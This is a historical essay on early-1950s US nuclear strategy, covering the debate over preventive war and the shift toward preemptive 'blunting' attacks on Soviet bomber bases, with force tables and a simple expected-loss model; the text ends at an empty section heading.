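# From prevention to preemption in US nuclear strategy of the early 1950s

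## Preventive war, preemptive attack and the nuclear balance, 1949 to 1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Over the next six years both countries built up their arsenals, the United States much faster. Some US Air Force officers argued in these years that the country should fight while its lead lasted. Air Force planning later came to rely instead on destroying Soviet bombers on their airfields once a Soviet attack looked imminent.

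A *preventive war* is a war that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to worsen, with no enemy attack in sight. The United States would have started one if it had bombed Soviet reactors and airfields in some quiet month of 1950 because its analysts expected 200 Soviet bombs by 1954. A *preemptive attack* is one that a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to attack. If American agents had reported in 1955 that Soviet crews were loading atomic bombs, and American bombers had hit the airfields that night in response, the strike would have been preemptive.

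Preventive war and preemption might involve bombing the same airfields, but they differ in motive and in the time available. A government considering preventive war can choose the month to attack, and it argues for war by forecasting where the nuclear balance will stand years later. Preemption leaves a government only days or hours to act and depends on reading the enemy's preparations correctly, because a government that misreads them starts the war it feared.

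Either kind of attack would be a *first strike*, meaning the opening nuclear attack of a war. The temptation to strike first depends largely on what the victim would have left afterwards. A *second-strike force* is a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. Bombers parked in the open on known bases make a poor second-strike force. *Parity* means that each side can do the other unacceptable damage, even if their arsenals differ in size. A country with 200 bombs can have parity with a country that has 2,000 if enough of the 200 would reach their targets.

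Preemption also needs warning. *Strategic warning* is evidence, received before an enemy's forces take off, that the enemy is preparing to attack. *Tactical warning* is the detection of an attack already under way, for example by radar, and it comes too late to catch the bombers on the ground. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that a government could either "go late" and absorb the blow, or "go early" and start an unnecessary war. In his judgment, both sides in the 1950s nonetheless had a strong incentive to strike first. When striking first offers such a large advantage, fear of attack can itself cause war, a condition known as *crisis instability*.

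### The American institutions

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) held the long-range nuclear bombers. Its official chronology, *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1981* (Hopkins, 1982), dates SAC's founding to March 1946, when it had a single group of aircraft able to deliver an atomic bomb. General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the bombing of Japan in 1945, took command in October 1948 and stayed until 1957. He inherited poorly trained crews whose bombing accuracy fell well short of what the command wanted. Under him, SAC grew from about 52,000 people at the end of 1948 to about 144,500 three years later. According to Moody's *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), SAC had become the centrepiece of national strategy by 1953, partly because strategic air power looked like the only form of strength the country could afford.

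LeMay answered to both the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Air Force gave him his people and aircraft, and its Washington headquarters, the Air Staff, prepared plans, budgets and intelligence estimates for the Air Force chief of staff. The Joint Chiefs, a body that brought together the heads of the armed services, approved the war plans and advised the president. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's body for security policy, ranked above both and stated official US strategy in numbered papers. In September 1948, for example, President Truman endorsed NSC 30, which held that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war and must plan accordingly.

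### The forces on each side

The American warhead totals in the table are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet totals are later estimates by outside researchers, taken from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a compilation republished by the Indian disarmament group CNDP India. The table sets these estimates beside the figures Washington had at the time: forecasts from the spring of 1950 for 1950 to 1952, and an intelligence estimate of February 1954 for later years. The bomber figures for both sides come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran.

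| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (later estimate) | Soviet warheads (Washington's estimate then) | US strategic bombers | Soviet intercontinental bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949: first Soviet atomic test | 170 | 1 | – | 447 | none listed |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 | 462 | none listed |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–40 | 569 | none listed |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 | 660 | none listed |
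| 1953: first Soviet thermonuclear test | 1,169 | 120 | 180 | 720 | none listed |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 240 | 1,035 | none listed |
| 1955: first Soviet "superbomb" test | 2,422 | 200 | 390 | 1,260 | none listed |

The columns do not line up perfectly. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, treat the Energy Department's totals as counts for fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June. The American bomber figures are for December. Older histories also give higher American warhead numbers, such as Holloway's 369 for 1950 against the official 299, but none of these differences changes the picture much.

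The table shows that the American lead in warheads widened every year, from 169 in 1949 to more than 2,200 in 1955. The ratio fell from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to about 10 to 1 in 1953, then rose to 12 to 1 by 1955. People in Washington worried about the absolute amount of damage the smaller Soviet arsenal could do, which was growing. The Soviet Union could reach parity in that sense while the United States was still far ahead by every numerical measure.

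Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, meant that even a handful of bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. They use a fission bomb to ignite a much larger explosion. Truman announced the American programme in January 1950, and the first full test, in November 1952, yielded 10 megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested what Holloway calls an intermediate type in August 1953, and in November 1955 it showed that it too could build a "superbomb". By then an American test had reached 15 megatons, over a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. According to Energy Department figures, the number of American warheads roughly doubled between 1953 and 1955, while their combined yield rose from 73 megatons to 2,880.

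The bomber columns need more care. Early on, many of SAC's aircraft could not have carried an atomic bomb at all. Norris and Cochran give 60 modified bombers in December 1948, 225 at the start of 1950 and 264 that July, when the command had something like 500 bombers in all. The stockpile was thin too, and it overtook the number of bombers only in 1952. (Hopkins's counts of every bomber assigned to SAC run higher than those in the table, at 525, 520 and 669 for the first three years, probably because they take in aircraft used for training or under repair.)

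The entry "None listed" also somewhat overstates the American advantage. Norris and colleagues include the B-29, a medium-range bomber of the Second World War, in the American column but leave out the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of it. Geography explains the difference in treatment. SAC could fly B-29s from bases in Britain and elsewhere and refuel some of them in the air, whereas the Soviet Union had no bases near the United States, and a Tu-4 could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. American officers did not dismiss one-way flights for their own crews. In 1947 an article in the Air Force's professional journal recommended them against the Soviet Union. So before 1956 the Soviet Union posed a small and clumsy threat to American cities, though the table might suggest it posed none.

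### What Washington thought the Soviet Union had

American intelligence at first underestimated the Soviet atomic program. Before the first Soviet test, the CIA told Congress and the armed services, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the Soviet Union would have at most 50 bombs in 1955 if it finished its first in 1950, and at most 20 if it finished its first in 1953. The test came several years earlier than the agency had thought probable, though twenty months behind the Soviet government's schedule. Soviet plants produced enough plutonium for a second and a third bomb only in November and December 1949.

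After the test, Truman asked for a review of strategy. The resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* of April 1950, was drafted under Paul Nitze of the State Department. It warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack. Its forecasts of the Soviet stockpile, taken from the CIA, rose from 10–20 bombs in mid-1950 to 70–135 in mid-1953 and 200 in mid-1954. The figure for 1950 was too high, but the ranges for the next three years include the numbers researchers now think are right.

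Nitze's group gave special weight to the last number, 200 bombs. *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reprints the reasoning. A planner might expect 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent to land on target, so 200 bombs would put about 100 on the United States, enough to "seriously damage this country". The day the Soviet Union reached 200 would therefore be a critical date. Such an attack would also require aircraft, and the drafters believed the Soviet Union already had more than enough. They must have assumed that it would use the Tu-4 and accept losing the crews.

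As the Soviet stockpile grew, US estimates increasingly overstated it. In February 1954 the CIA, in *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), estimated that the Soviet Union had 180 weapons at the end of 1953 and would have 390 by the middle of 1955, assuming it made only bombs of about 40 kilotons. The later estimates are 120 and 200. The analysts acknowledged that they might be wrong, partly because they had almost no evidence on the plants that separate uranium-235 and had to average several possibilities. They had a fair idea of the power of the Soviet reactors, which make plutonium, the other bomb material. Another of their worked examples gave the Soviet Union a dozen one-megaton weapons by the end of 1953, nearly two years before it tested a superbomb.

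The error about bombers was larger. In 1955 Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of them than the United States, and a "bomber gap" scare followed. Norris and his co-authors first estimated that the Soviet intercontinental force had 22 aircraft at the end of 1956. The 1997 revision raised that to 40, compared with SAC's 1,470.

These mistakes matter because officers who wanted war before a certain date were relying on a forecast of that date. By the later estimates, the Soviet Union had the critical 200 bombs about a year later than forecast in NSC 68, and it took longer still to build a bomber fleet that could carry them to America and return. An American government that went to war to beat the deadline would therefore have fought earlier than its own reasoning required.

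### One phrase for two ideas

American officers of the late 1940s seldom distinguished preventive war from preemptive attack. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, examined the war plans, speeches and memoranda of those years and found that officers used "preventive war" for both. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie is the clearest example. In an April 1948 memorandum to the Navy's General Board, he hinted that the United States might launch a surprise bacteriological attack if it had evidence that the Soviet Union meant to attack with biological weapons, which is preemption or close to it. In the same memorandum, he strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

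In the Air Force's professional journal that year, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann argued for war against an enemy already preparing to attack. Gentile calls this a case for preventive war, but war against such an enemy would be preemptive.

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, went further and rejected the distinction between preventive war and preemptive attack. In a report on the air war against Japan, of which he was the main author, he argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". Destroying that force before it was used would then be defence. By this reasoning, building bombers would itself be an attack, and every preventive war would be preemptive. Anderson's superiors did not accept this argument. When he publicly recommended war against the Soviet Union in 1950, the Air Force chief of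 staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

Official language was just as imprecise. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, under the physicist Karl Compton, advised that the country be ready to take offensive measures "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us". This could mean years before or hours before. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the passage for the president's attention because a change of that size was a political decision. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, explained in a covering letter that the passage concerned making it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Such "retaliation" would be a first strike, since the enemy would not yet have attacked.

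Gentile suggests that one reason for the vagueness is that Americans believed their country did not strike first, so leaders who wanted it to were often cryptic. Another reason was probably that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949, so nobody had needed to say whether American bombers should strike while the threat was growing or when an attack was imminent.

His article needs care as evidence because he shares the habit he documents. He defines preventive war as hitting an enemy once it seems to pose a threat of strategic bombing, which is nearer to preemption. His article therefore cannot be used to count the officers who wanted a war with no Soviet attack in prospect. The war plans of the period were not plans for starting a war either. Offtackle, the emergency plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, began with Soviet offensives in Europe, the Middle East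 and the Far East, to which the United States would respond with atomic bombing. Truman rejected preventive war outright and wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace".

The idea of striking a Soviet force that was preparing to attack was already familiar in 1947 and 1948, when it was called preventive war. By the time Air Force officers argued in the 1950s for hitting Soviet airfields on warning of an attack, the emphasis had changed, because there were now Soviet atomic bombs to destroy, and so had the vocabulary.

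## The case for attacking before the Soviet Union caught up

The officers who wanted an early war with the Soviet Union argued that American nuclear superiority was temporary, because the Soviet Union could build bombs and bombers too. Few people in Washington disputed this. The officers also predicted that war was likely whatever the United States did. They reasoned that a war in 1950 might destroy a few American cities, while a war in 1956 might destroy the country. If war was coming anyway and every year of delay made it worse, they concluded, the United States should fight immediately, or at least issue an ultimatum while it could still risk carrying out the threat.

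The historian Marc Trachtenberg named his article on this reasoning *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), after the accounting term for something that loses value over time. He argued that worry about the shifting nuclear balance influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954 and was shared well beyond a few generals. In his account, American officials felt weak in 1950, when the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States had not yet rearmed, and this made them cautious in the Korean War. By 1952 and 1953 rearmament had given them far more bombs and bombers, and they became more willing to risk escalation, though they expected their stronger position to last only a few years.

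### Calls for war

General George Kenney made the case at greatest length. He had been SAC's first commander, before LeMay, and by 1950 he headed the Air University, the Air Force's group of officer schools in Alabama. On 29 April 1950, two days after a conference of Air Force commanders, he sent his conclusions to Vandenberg, the chief of staff.

Most of the letter is about how badly a war would go if the Soviet Union started it. Kenney thought the official estimates of Soviet strength were too low. He believed the Soviet Union might have 1,500 copies of the B-29 by mid-1952, compared with the 1,200 that Air Force intelligence expected, and as many as 300 atomic bombs. (The later estimate for 1952 is 50 bombs.) He admitted that the number of bombs could be much lower, but argued that planners had to prepare for whatever was possible.

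He also thought Offtackle, the current war plan, was unrealistic. If the United States waited for the Soviet Union to strike, it would lose continental Europe and very probably Britain, and he found another Normandy landing almost inconceivable against an enemy with atomic weapons. Holding a line in Germany would take some 7,500 supporting aircraft, which the European allies could not operate even if the United States supplied the planes. At home, American fighters would probably intercept none of the first wave in a surprise attack. SAC would need time to launch its own first atomic strike, and if Soviet bombers came back every day for a week, the public might demand that the government ask for terms. He concluded that the only sure way to win was to "take the offensive as soon as possible".

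Kenney argued that this would not be a preventive war because the cold war was already a war. It would still have been preventive, since he pointed to no Soviet attack in preparation and urged haste because of the military balance he expected two years later.

His comparison also mixed the timing of the war with who struck first. He wanted an early war begun by the United States and feared a later one begun by a Soviet surprise attack. Some of the extra losses in the later war would come from the surprise, and a government could reduce those without attacking anyone. Kenney knew this, and in the same letter he asked for faster work on radar, more fighters on alert, guards against sabotage, and fighter cover for the airfields in Labrador and Newfoundland where SAC's bombers would refuel.

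Orvil Anderson, whose Air War College was one of Kenney's schools, made a similar case in public four months later. He told a newspaper in Montgomery, Alabama, that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if given the order. The remark followed from his lectures, in which, according to Gentile, he argued that most of an attacking bomber force would always get through, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source.

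Vandenberg removed Anderson for openly challenging the official policy of containment and frightening the public, not because he was soft on the Soviet Union himself. Meilinger (1989), in *Hoyt S. Vandenberg, the life of a general*, describes the chief of staff as a true cold warrior, who in 1948 compared communism to a spreading disease. Kenney, who had made much the same case as Anderson in a private letter, kept his command until he retired in 1951. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that September that the affair had brought his view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have.

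Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, a civilian, had caused a similar stir days earlier. At the Boston Navy Yard in August 1950, he said the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". His wording left it unclear whether he wanted a war or wanted Soviet leaders to believe one was coming.

The argument returned in secret papers once both countries were close to having hydrogen bombs. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) describes two of them. In one, "The Coming National Crisis" (1953), Air Staff planners warned that Soviet nuclear growth would soon put the United States in a position it could not manage militarily. They stopped just short of recommending an attack, but wrote that the country had to decide before then whether to trust its survival to the restraint of the Soviet leaders or to prepare for decisions that might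 bring general war.

In 1954 the Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group, a small planning staff, suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war in the near future, before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded.

Historians disagree about how seriously American officials took the case for preventive war. The Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* holds that the United States never seriously considered it during its atomic monopoly. Writing in 1959, Brodie called it a live issue before 1950, but only among a very small and earnest minority. Buhite and Hamel (1990), in *War for Peace*, trace the question from 1945 to 1955, and Trachtenberg found the thinking behind it in many more offices than Brodie's description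 suggests. These judgments can be reconciled, since no president adopted preventive war, but many officials who would never have proposed it believed that time was on the Soviet side.

### Coercion while superiority lasted

Colonel Raymond Sleeper, who taught at the Air War College, wanted to use American superiority to change Soviet behaviour, if possible without a general war. Dean (1984), in *Project Control*, traces the idea to a 1948 briefing where Air Force officers told the State Department about their plans for bombing Soviet cities. George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, two of the department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, objected strongly. Sleeper came away thinking the Air Force had prepared a war plan that political leaders might never be willing to use.

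His model was British. In the 1920s and 1930s Britain had used aircraft to impose its will on tribes in the Middle East, which cost less than sending troops. Sleeper proposed to do something similar to the Soviet Union. He thought it would take air superiority, detailed intelligence about Soviet society, clearly stated demands, constant communication with the enemy's leaders, and a group inside the country that was able to accept American terms and make them stick. (The tribes, of course, had not been able to bomb London.)

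Project Control, as he named the study, ran from August 1953 to March 1954 and was short of staff and money for much of that time. More than a hundred student officers worked on it, along with outside scholars such as Merle Fainsod of Harvard and Walt Rostow of MIT. They first examined whether the Western powers could have restrained Germany and Japan by such means in the 1930s. Then they drew up a plan for the Soviet Union in three phases, called persuasion, pressure and administration.

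Persuasion meant air patrols up to the edge of Soviet territory, reconnaissance flights deep inside it, and diplomatic pressure to unify Germany and dismantle the Iron Curtain. If that failed, the United States would begin the pressure phase while it was still superior. The U.S. Air Force's *War Gaming Project Control* (1954), a memorandum asking the CIA for help, defines pressure as "limited and general war actions". According to Dean, the main feature of this phase was an atomic offensive, aimed chiefly at military targets and above all at the Soviet long-range air force. The attacks would grow heavier by stages to give Soviet leaders an early chance to negotiate. Administration covered the period after the war.

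Project Control was therefore a plan for coercion with a preventive war as its second stage. Unlike what Kenney wanted, the plan in theory let Soviet leaders avoid war by giving in. But they would have had little reason to do so, because Sleeper's analysts ultimately hoped to "assist and develop a new government in Russia". Rulers who suspect that compliance will lead to their removal may well prefer to fight.

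The plan assumed that the United States would stay ahead of the Soviet Union in both nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them until at least 1957. Sleeper's team accepted that once the Soviet Union reached parity, the United States would no longer be able to coerce it.

Sleeper briefed the Air Force's senior commanders, including LeMay, in May 1954. Over the summer he briefed the secretary of defense, the director of the CIA and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Radford was enthusiastic. He believed that the country already had the military strength for the plan and that it should go to the White House, but also that it would be practical only if the allies agreed unanimously, a demanding condition. The CIA lent people for a war game, but one of its officials, Richard Bissell, noted that taking part implied no support for the conclusions. Later that year Sleeper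 returned to a bomber unit, and without him the proposals soon faded. Tami Davis Biddle's article on the project, *Handling the Soviet Threat* (1989), places it within the wider debate on American strategy in those years. The project's pressure phase belongs to the part of that debate about preventive war.

The Joint Chiefs as a body used the same reasoning about time but did not ask for a war or an ultimatum. Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*, describes several warnings they gave in 1954 that the nuclear advantage was running out. In May they forecast that both countries would have plentiful atomic weapons before 1959. In June they advised against further negotiation with the Soviet Union until it showed a basic change of attitude. In November they warned that without "timely and dynamic action" the United States might have to choose within a few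 years between accommodating Soviet designs and resisting them under unfavourable conditions.

The Chiefs never explained what the action should be. When the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, asked them for specific steps against limited aggression, they suggested that some agency of the National Security Council work them out. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted policy to start from the fact that total war would be an incalculable disaster, and he opposed steps that looked provocative. According to Watson, the Chiefs and Dulles agreed that the American advantage was shrinking but disagreed about what that meant for policy.

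### When an early war would pay

The argument for preventive war comes down to a comparison of losses. A government that cares only about keeping its own losses low should attack now if

q × L > N

where q is the chance that war comes anyway, L is the loss in that later war, and N is the loss in a war now. A government that waits suffers L with probability q and nothing if peace holds, so its expected loss is q × L. A government that attacks now suffers N for certain.

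Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an early war would kill 5 million Americans and a later one 80 million. The argument for attacking early then holds if q, the chance of the later war, exceeds 5/80, or about 6 percent. On these figures, even someone who thought peace had a 90 percent chance of lasting would have to favour an early war. The advocates usually spoke as if war were close to certain, but their argument did not need that if an early war would kill far fewer Americans than a later one.

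If Soviet retaliation raised the death toll of the early war to 40 million and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Every Soviet bomb that could reach the United States after an American attack therefore weakened the case for attacking, though it also made the advocates feel more pressed for time. If both were right about Soviet forces, the Advance Study Group in 1954 needed to be much surer that war was coming than Kenney had needed to be in 1950.

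An ultimatum lowers the expected loss because war follows only if the Soviet Union refuses. With N at 40 and an even chance that Soviet leaders would give in, the expected loss from the ultimatum is 20, and q need only exceed 25 percent. This helps to explain why coercion appealed to people who thought the losses from an outright attack would be too great. But the calculation holds only if the United States would attack after a refusal and if a Soviet concession would remove the danger for good. If the United States were bluffing and the Soviet Union refused, the original danger would remain and Soviet leaders would be more hostile.

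N and L count only American losses, but Western Europe would also have suffered early in any war, since Soviet armies could overrun much of it and Soviet medium bombers could reach its cities. The inequality also leaves out Americans' moral aversion to starting a war. The Department of Defense considers this aversion probably the most important reason why the country did not use its monopoly.

### Whether war was coming anyway

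The advocates, and some of the people who planned for a Soviet attack, repeatedly gave dates for the start of war. Kenney wrote that a third world war would probably begin on 1 July 1952. A planning paper later released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, uses 1 June 1953. It lists the steps that the Soviet Union would have to take, or probably would take, in the 120 days before it opened hostilities, so that intelligence officers could watch for them. The planners needed some date to work from, but they chose this one partly because E. W. Paxson, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had written that 1953 was "the year" and June "the month".

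June 1953 came and went. Stalin had died in March, and the two sides in Korea signed an armistice in July.

Others in Washington had doubted the premise from the start. Kennan thought Stalin much less of an adventurer than Hitler, which undercut the favourite historical comparison of those who wanted to act early. According to Gentile, the early postwar studies of Soviet intentions concluded that Moscow would avoid a major war with the United States for several years, and that any war would result from Soviet leaders misjudging the risks. In October 1953 the government's main statement of security policy, NSC 162/2, which Alpha History reprints, warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to deal American industry a crippling blow. NSC 162/2 took this capability as seriously as Kenney did, but judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would deliberately start a general war.

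Whether a war would be deliberate or accidental matters for q. American restraint could not lower the odds of war if Soviet leaders had already decided to attack at a time of their choosing. But if the danger was miscalculation, the United States could lower the odds by making its commitments clear, or raise them by flying bombers along the Soviet border and talking about ultimatums.

The inequality also leaves out any effect that L might have on q. In their appraisal of May 1954, the Joint Chiefs expected that once both countries had plenty of atomic weapons, each would be strongly inhibited from starting a general war, and they feared that the Soviet Union would expand through local aggression instead. If they were right, a rise in L would lower q. Suppose, with invented figures again, that L rises from 20 to 80 as the arsenals grow and that fear of such a war cuts q from 20 percent to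 4 percent. The expected loss from waiting then falls from 4 to 3.2, even though a later war would be four times as bad.

This reply is limited because fear of a catastrophic war does not rule out false alarms or mistakes, and nobody in 1954 could have known that q would settle at a low number. The absence of a war since then does not prove that q was low, because a country can run a 20 percent risk and be lucky, but that absence does count against those who treated war as certain. With N at 40, their case required a better than even chance of war, and they never offered evidence for a chance that high.

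### Whether the United States could win quickly

N was small only if an atomic attack would end the war quickly. Kenney hoped that heavy first blows might compel the Soviet Union to accept American terms. The Joint Chiefs had commissioned a study of nearly the same question and had received its findings a year before his letter.

The committee had two members from each of the three services and was headed by an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon. Its May 1949 report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive*, estimated that the US plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities with atomic weapons would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The attack would not appreciably weaken the Soviet will to fight, and might strengthen it by confirming Soviet propaganda about the United States. The committee still favoured the atomic offensive in a war,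 since nothing else could do serious damage so rapidly. But it did not expect the bombing to defeat the Soviet Union, and Holloway notes that the planners wrote that assumption into Offtackle.

An attack in 1950 would probably have started a long war. The National Security Council's NSC 68 rejected preventive war that April, partly on the grounds that atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make the Soviet government capitulate.

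The military side of this objection weakened quickly. By 1954 the United States had ten times as many warheads as in the year of Harmon's report, and it was testing hydrogen bombs that aircraft could drop. Few Soviet cities could have survived an attack with that arsenal. But the Soviet Union had about 150 bombs by then, so even when the United States could hope to win quickly, it had to expect some retaliation.

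The scale of Soviet retaliation is less certain. The Soviet Union still depended on one-way flights and had fewer bombs than the CIA estimated, so retaliation against the United States in 1953 or 1954 would probably have been lighter than most people in Washington believed. On this point, the advocates of attacking had a better case than they or their critics knew. This does not make their overall argument sound, because a government has to decide using the estimates it has. Officers who cited those estimates to show how fast the Soviet Union was catching up could hardly ignore them when judging how much damage retaliation would do.

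### What would follow a victory

The argument also assumed that an early war would end the danger. If American bombers destroyed only the Soviet nuclear plants, the surviving government would rebuild, with a strong desire for revenge. To prevent this, the United States would have to replace the regime and somehow control a devastated country of more than 180 million people.

At the 1948 briefing, Kennan said that bombing Moscow and Leningrad would convince the Russians that the Americans were barbarians bent on destroying their society, and that the Russians would go on fighting indefinitely. Bohlen thought the psychological effects could endanger the peace for a hundred years.

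Sleeper's team at least took the question seriously. One of its three volumes on the Soviet Union examined the army, the party, the security services, the bureaucracy, the peasantry and the national minorities, in search of a group that might replace the Communist leadership. Another study that the Air Force paid for gave them little encouragement. Harvard's Russian Research Center, whose director, Clyde Kluckhohn, was also a consultant to Project Control, spent four years and about $900,000 on questionnaires and interviews with Russian émigrés. In *Study Finds Russian Revolt Improbable in Near Future*, Jencks reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that the Soviet people generally detested the regime but were unlikely to revolt in the foreseeable future. If they would not revolt in peacetime, it is hard to see why they would do so on behalf of a foreign power that had just bombed them.

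To include this risk in the inequality, let r be the chance that an early war leads to a later one as bad as the war it was supposed to avert. The government should then attack only if q × L > N + r × L. With N at 5, L at 80 and r at 20 percent, q has to exceed 26 percent, up from 6 percent without this risk. Even a successful first war with few losses is not worth fighting if it leaves the original danger largely in place.

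Kenney's letter contains nothing on how the United States would run the Soviet Union after "a real peace". Project Control included an administration phase, but when the Air Force ordered a war game of the plan in July 1954, it told the Air University to spend the first four months on persuasion and leave the rest for later.

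## Why Soviet bombers became the first target

Kenney wrote his letter just after a conference of Air Force commanders at which LeMay had drawn a different conclusion from similar estimates. Both men thought that by the middle of 1952 a Soviet attack could ruin the United States. Kenney told the conference that the country would have to go on the offensive some day, probably around 1 July 1952. LeMay wanted SAC to have bombers by that date that could destroy the Soviet atomic force within hours of an order. SAC would need new targets as well as new aircraft, because in 1950 it was still planning to bomb factories.

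### The plan to bomb industry

American planners had aimed at Soviet cities and industry since 1946. Under Trojan, the plan of early 1949, Strategic Air Command (SAC) would have dropped 133 atomic bombs on 70 industrial centres, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). Offtackle, which replaced it, raised the number of industrial areas to 123. SAC told the commanders on 26 April 1950 that medium bombers from Britain and B-36s from Alaska would drop 70 bombs on 32 targets on the sixth day. Bombing all 123 areas would take 30 to 40 days, if the British bases stayed usable for that long.

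This timetable suited a war against an enemy without atomic bombs. Wrecking a refinery weakens an army weeks or months later, and in 1948 SAC could wait. But wrecking a refinery does not stop an enemy from using bombs it has already built and aircraft that are ready to carry them.

In April 1950, LeMay believed that the Soviet Union had five or six bombs, and doubted it would attack with so few. He told the commanders that by mid-1952 it would be able to deliver at least 45 bombs on American targets, and perhaps as many as 90. Destroying Soviet industry would then be "an empty victory" if the United States were ruined at the same time. He quoted a recent study by the Joint Chiefs, which concluded that once each side could devastate the other, the one that struck first and achieved surprise would gain a tremendous advantage.

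SAC was the obvious target for a Soviet attack. LeMay said that in Stalin's place he could catch the command on the ground, and that "once you knock SAC out we are through". He asked for much better intelligence, a war footing for the Air Force, and money for an intercontinental force by July 1952. He also wanted the country's leaders to re-examine policies implying that the United States had to absorb the first atomic blow.

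The other generals were not sure that this last point was theirs to settle. General William Kepner observed that absorbing an attack was a matter of national policy. LeMay answered that he could not take an atomic attack on his bases and then carry out his mission, whatever the policy was. General Grubbs thought the armed forces should teach the public that the country did not have to take the first blow. (*The Early War Plans* credits LeMay with that remark, but in the conference transcript it is Grubbs's.)

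LeMay then said he did not want to attack the Soviet Union "tomorrow". A man, he said, could wait until somebody hit him on the head with a bat before deciding that the other was angry, or he could "start to swing and hit when the blow lands". He probably meant only that SAC should not wait for proof. Taken literally, the second option has both blows landing at the same time, which would be too late to catch a Soviet bomber on its airfield.

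Vandenberg raised a different objection. Even if SAC wrecked the Soviet atomic bases and American defences dealt with the bombers that got away, the Soviet army might still have enough supplies to reach the Atlantic coast and capture Britain. LeMay replied that bombing the railways would leave that army without ammunition. They disagreed about what the bombs were for, and while bombs were scarce, using more on airfields left fewer for railways and factories.

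### Blunting, retardation and destruction

By January 1954 the Joint Chiefs had divided SAC's work into three tasks, which LeMay described in a lecture at the National War College on 28 January. His chief of staff later returned the edited transcript (Montgomery 1954). *Blunting*, code-named Bravo, meant destroying the Soviet atomic force on the ground. *Retardation*, or Romeo, meant keeping Soviet armies from massing and advancing. *Destruction*, or Delta, meant systematically wrecking the resources that sustained the Soviet war effort. A bomber base would be a blunting target, a railway bridge behind the front a retardation target, and a steelworks in the Urals a destruction target.

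The Joint Chiefs had given blunting the highest priority, much as LeMay had urged in 1950. Yet most of SAC's targets were still in the destruction category, and the Chiefs had designated none for retardation, which other American commanders were still proposing. LeMay said that blunting came first "in point of time", but that SAC could attack all three kinds of target at once. SAC had enough aircraft to consider this. Its fleet had grown from 512 bombers in April 1950, half of them able to carry an atomic bomb, to about 835, roughly 90 percent of which could.

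After the lecture, a Marine colonel asked about the chances of destroying Soviet atomic forces on the ground. LeMay said he could not give a specific answer, but explained why he had to try. An old rule of air warfare held that an air force must defeat the enemy's air force before doing anything else. When he took over SAC, the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and little means of delivering one, so he could ignore the rule and plan to bomb industry first. As the Soviet stockpile grew, he went "back to the rule book".

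LeMay said the best chance of stopping Soviet bombers was to destroy them before they took off. He did not think the United States could rely on fighters to shoot them down over America. Gentile quotes a general of the late 1940s who put the idea more bluntly: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Earlier in his lecture, LeMay had explained why no existing air defence could stop SAC. High-flying bombers gave gunners little time to fire, and crews could jam radar or confuse it with strips of foil. He rated Soviet crews well below his own, but much of this reasoning would have applied to them too.

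Blunting was also SAC's most difficult task, as LeMay said twice. His crews expected to bomb by radar, through cloud or darkness. Factory districts usually show up on a radar screen, but many airfields do not. SAC practiced bombing such targets near Springfield, Missouri, using coordinates in a cornfield about eight miles from the town. Crews worked from 17-year-old target material, like some of what SAC had for the Soviet Union. They aimed at something visible on radar, such as a railway yard, and the bombing computer shifted the drop to the cornfield. Half of the simulated bombs fell within 2,600 feet of the target, compared with 1,500 or 1,600 feet in SAC's radar practice generally.

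An atomic bomb could still be effective with an error of that size, but only if SAC knew where the airfield was. LeMay counted about 600 Soviet airfields and wanted to be able to bomb all of them in the first attack. He expected this to use up a large share of the stockpile. He said the United States would be able to use that many weapons on airfields long before the Soviet Union could.

### When the bombers would leave

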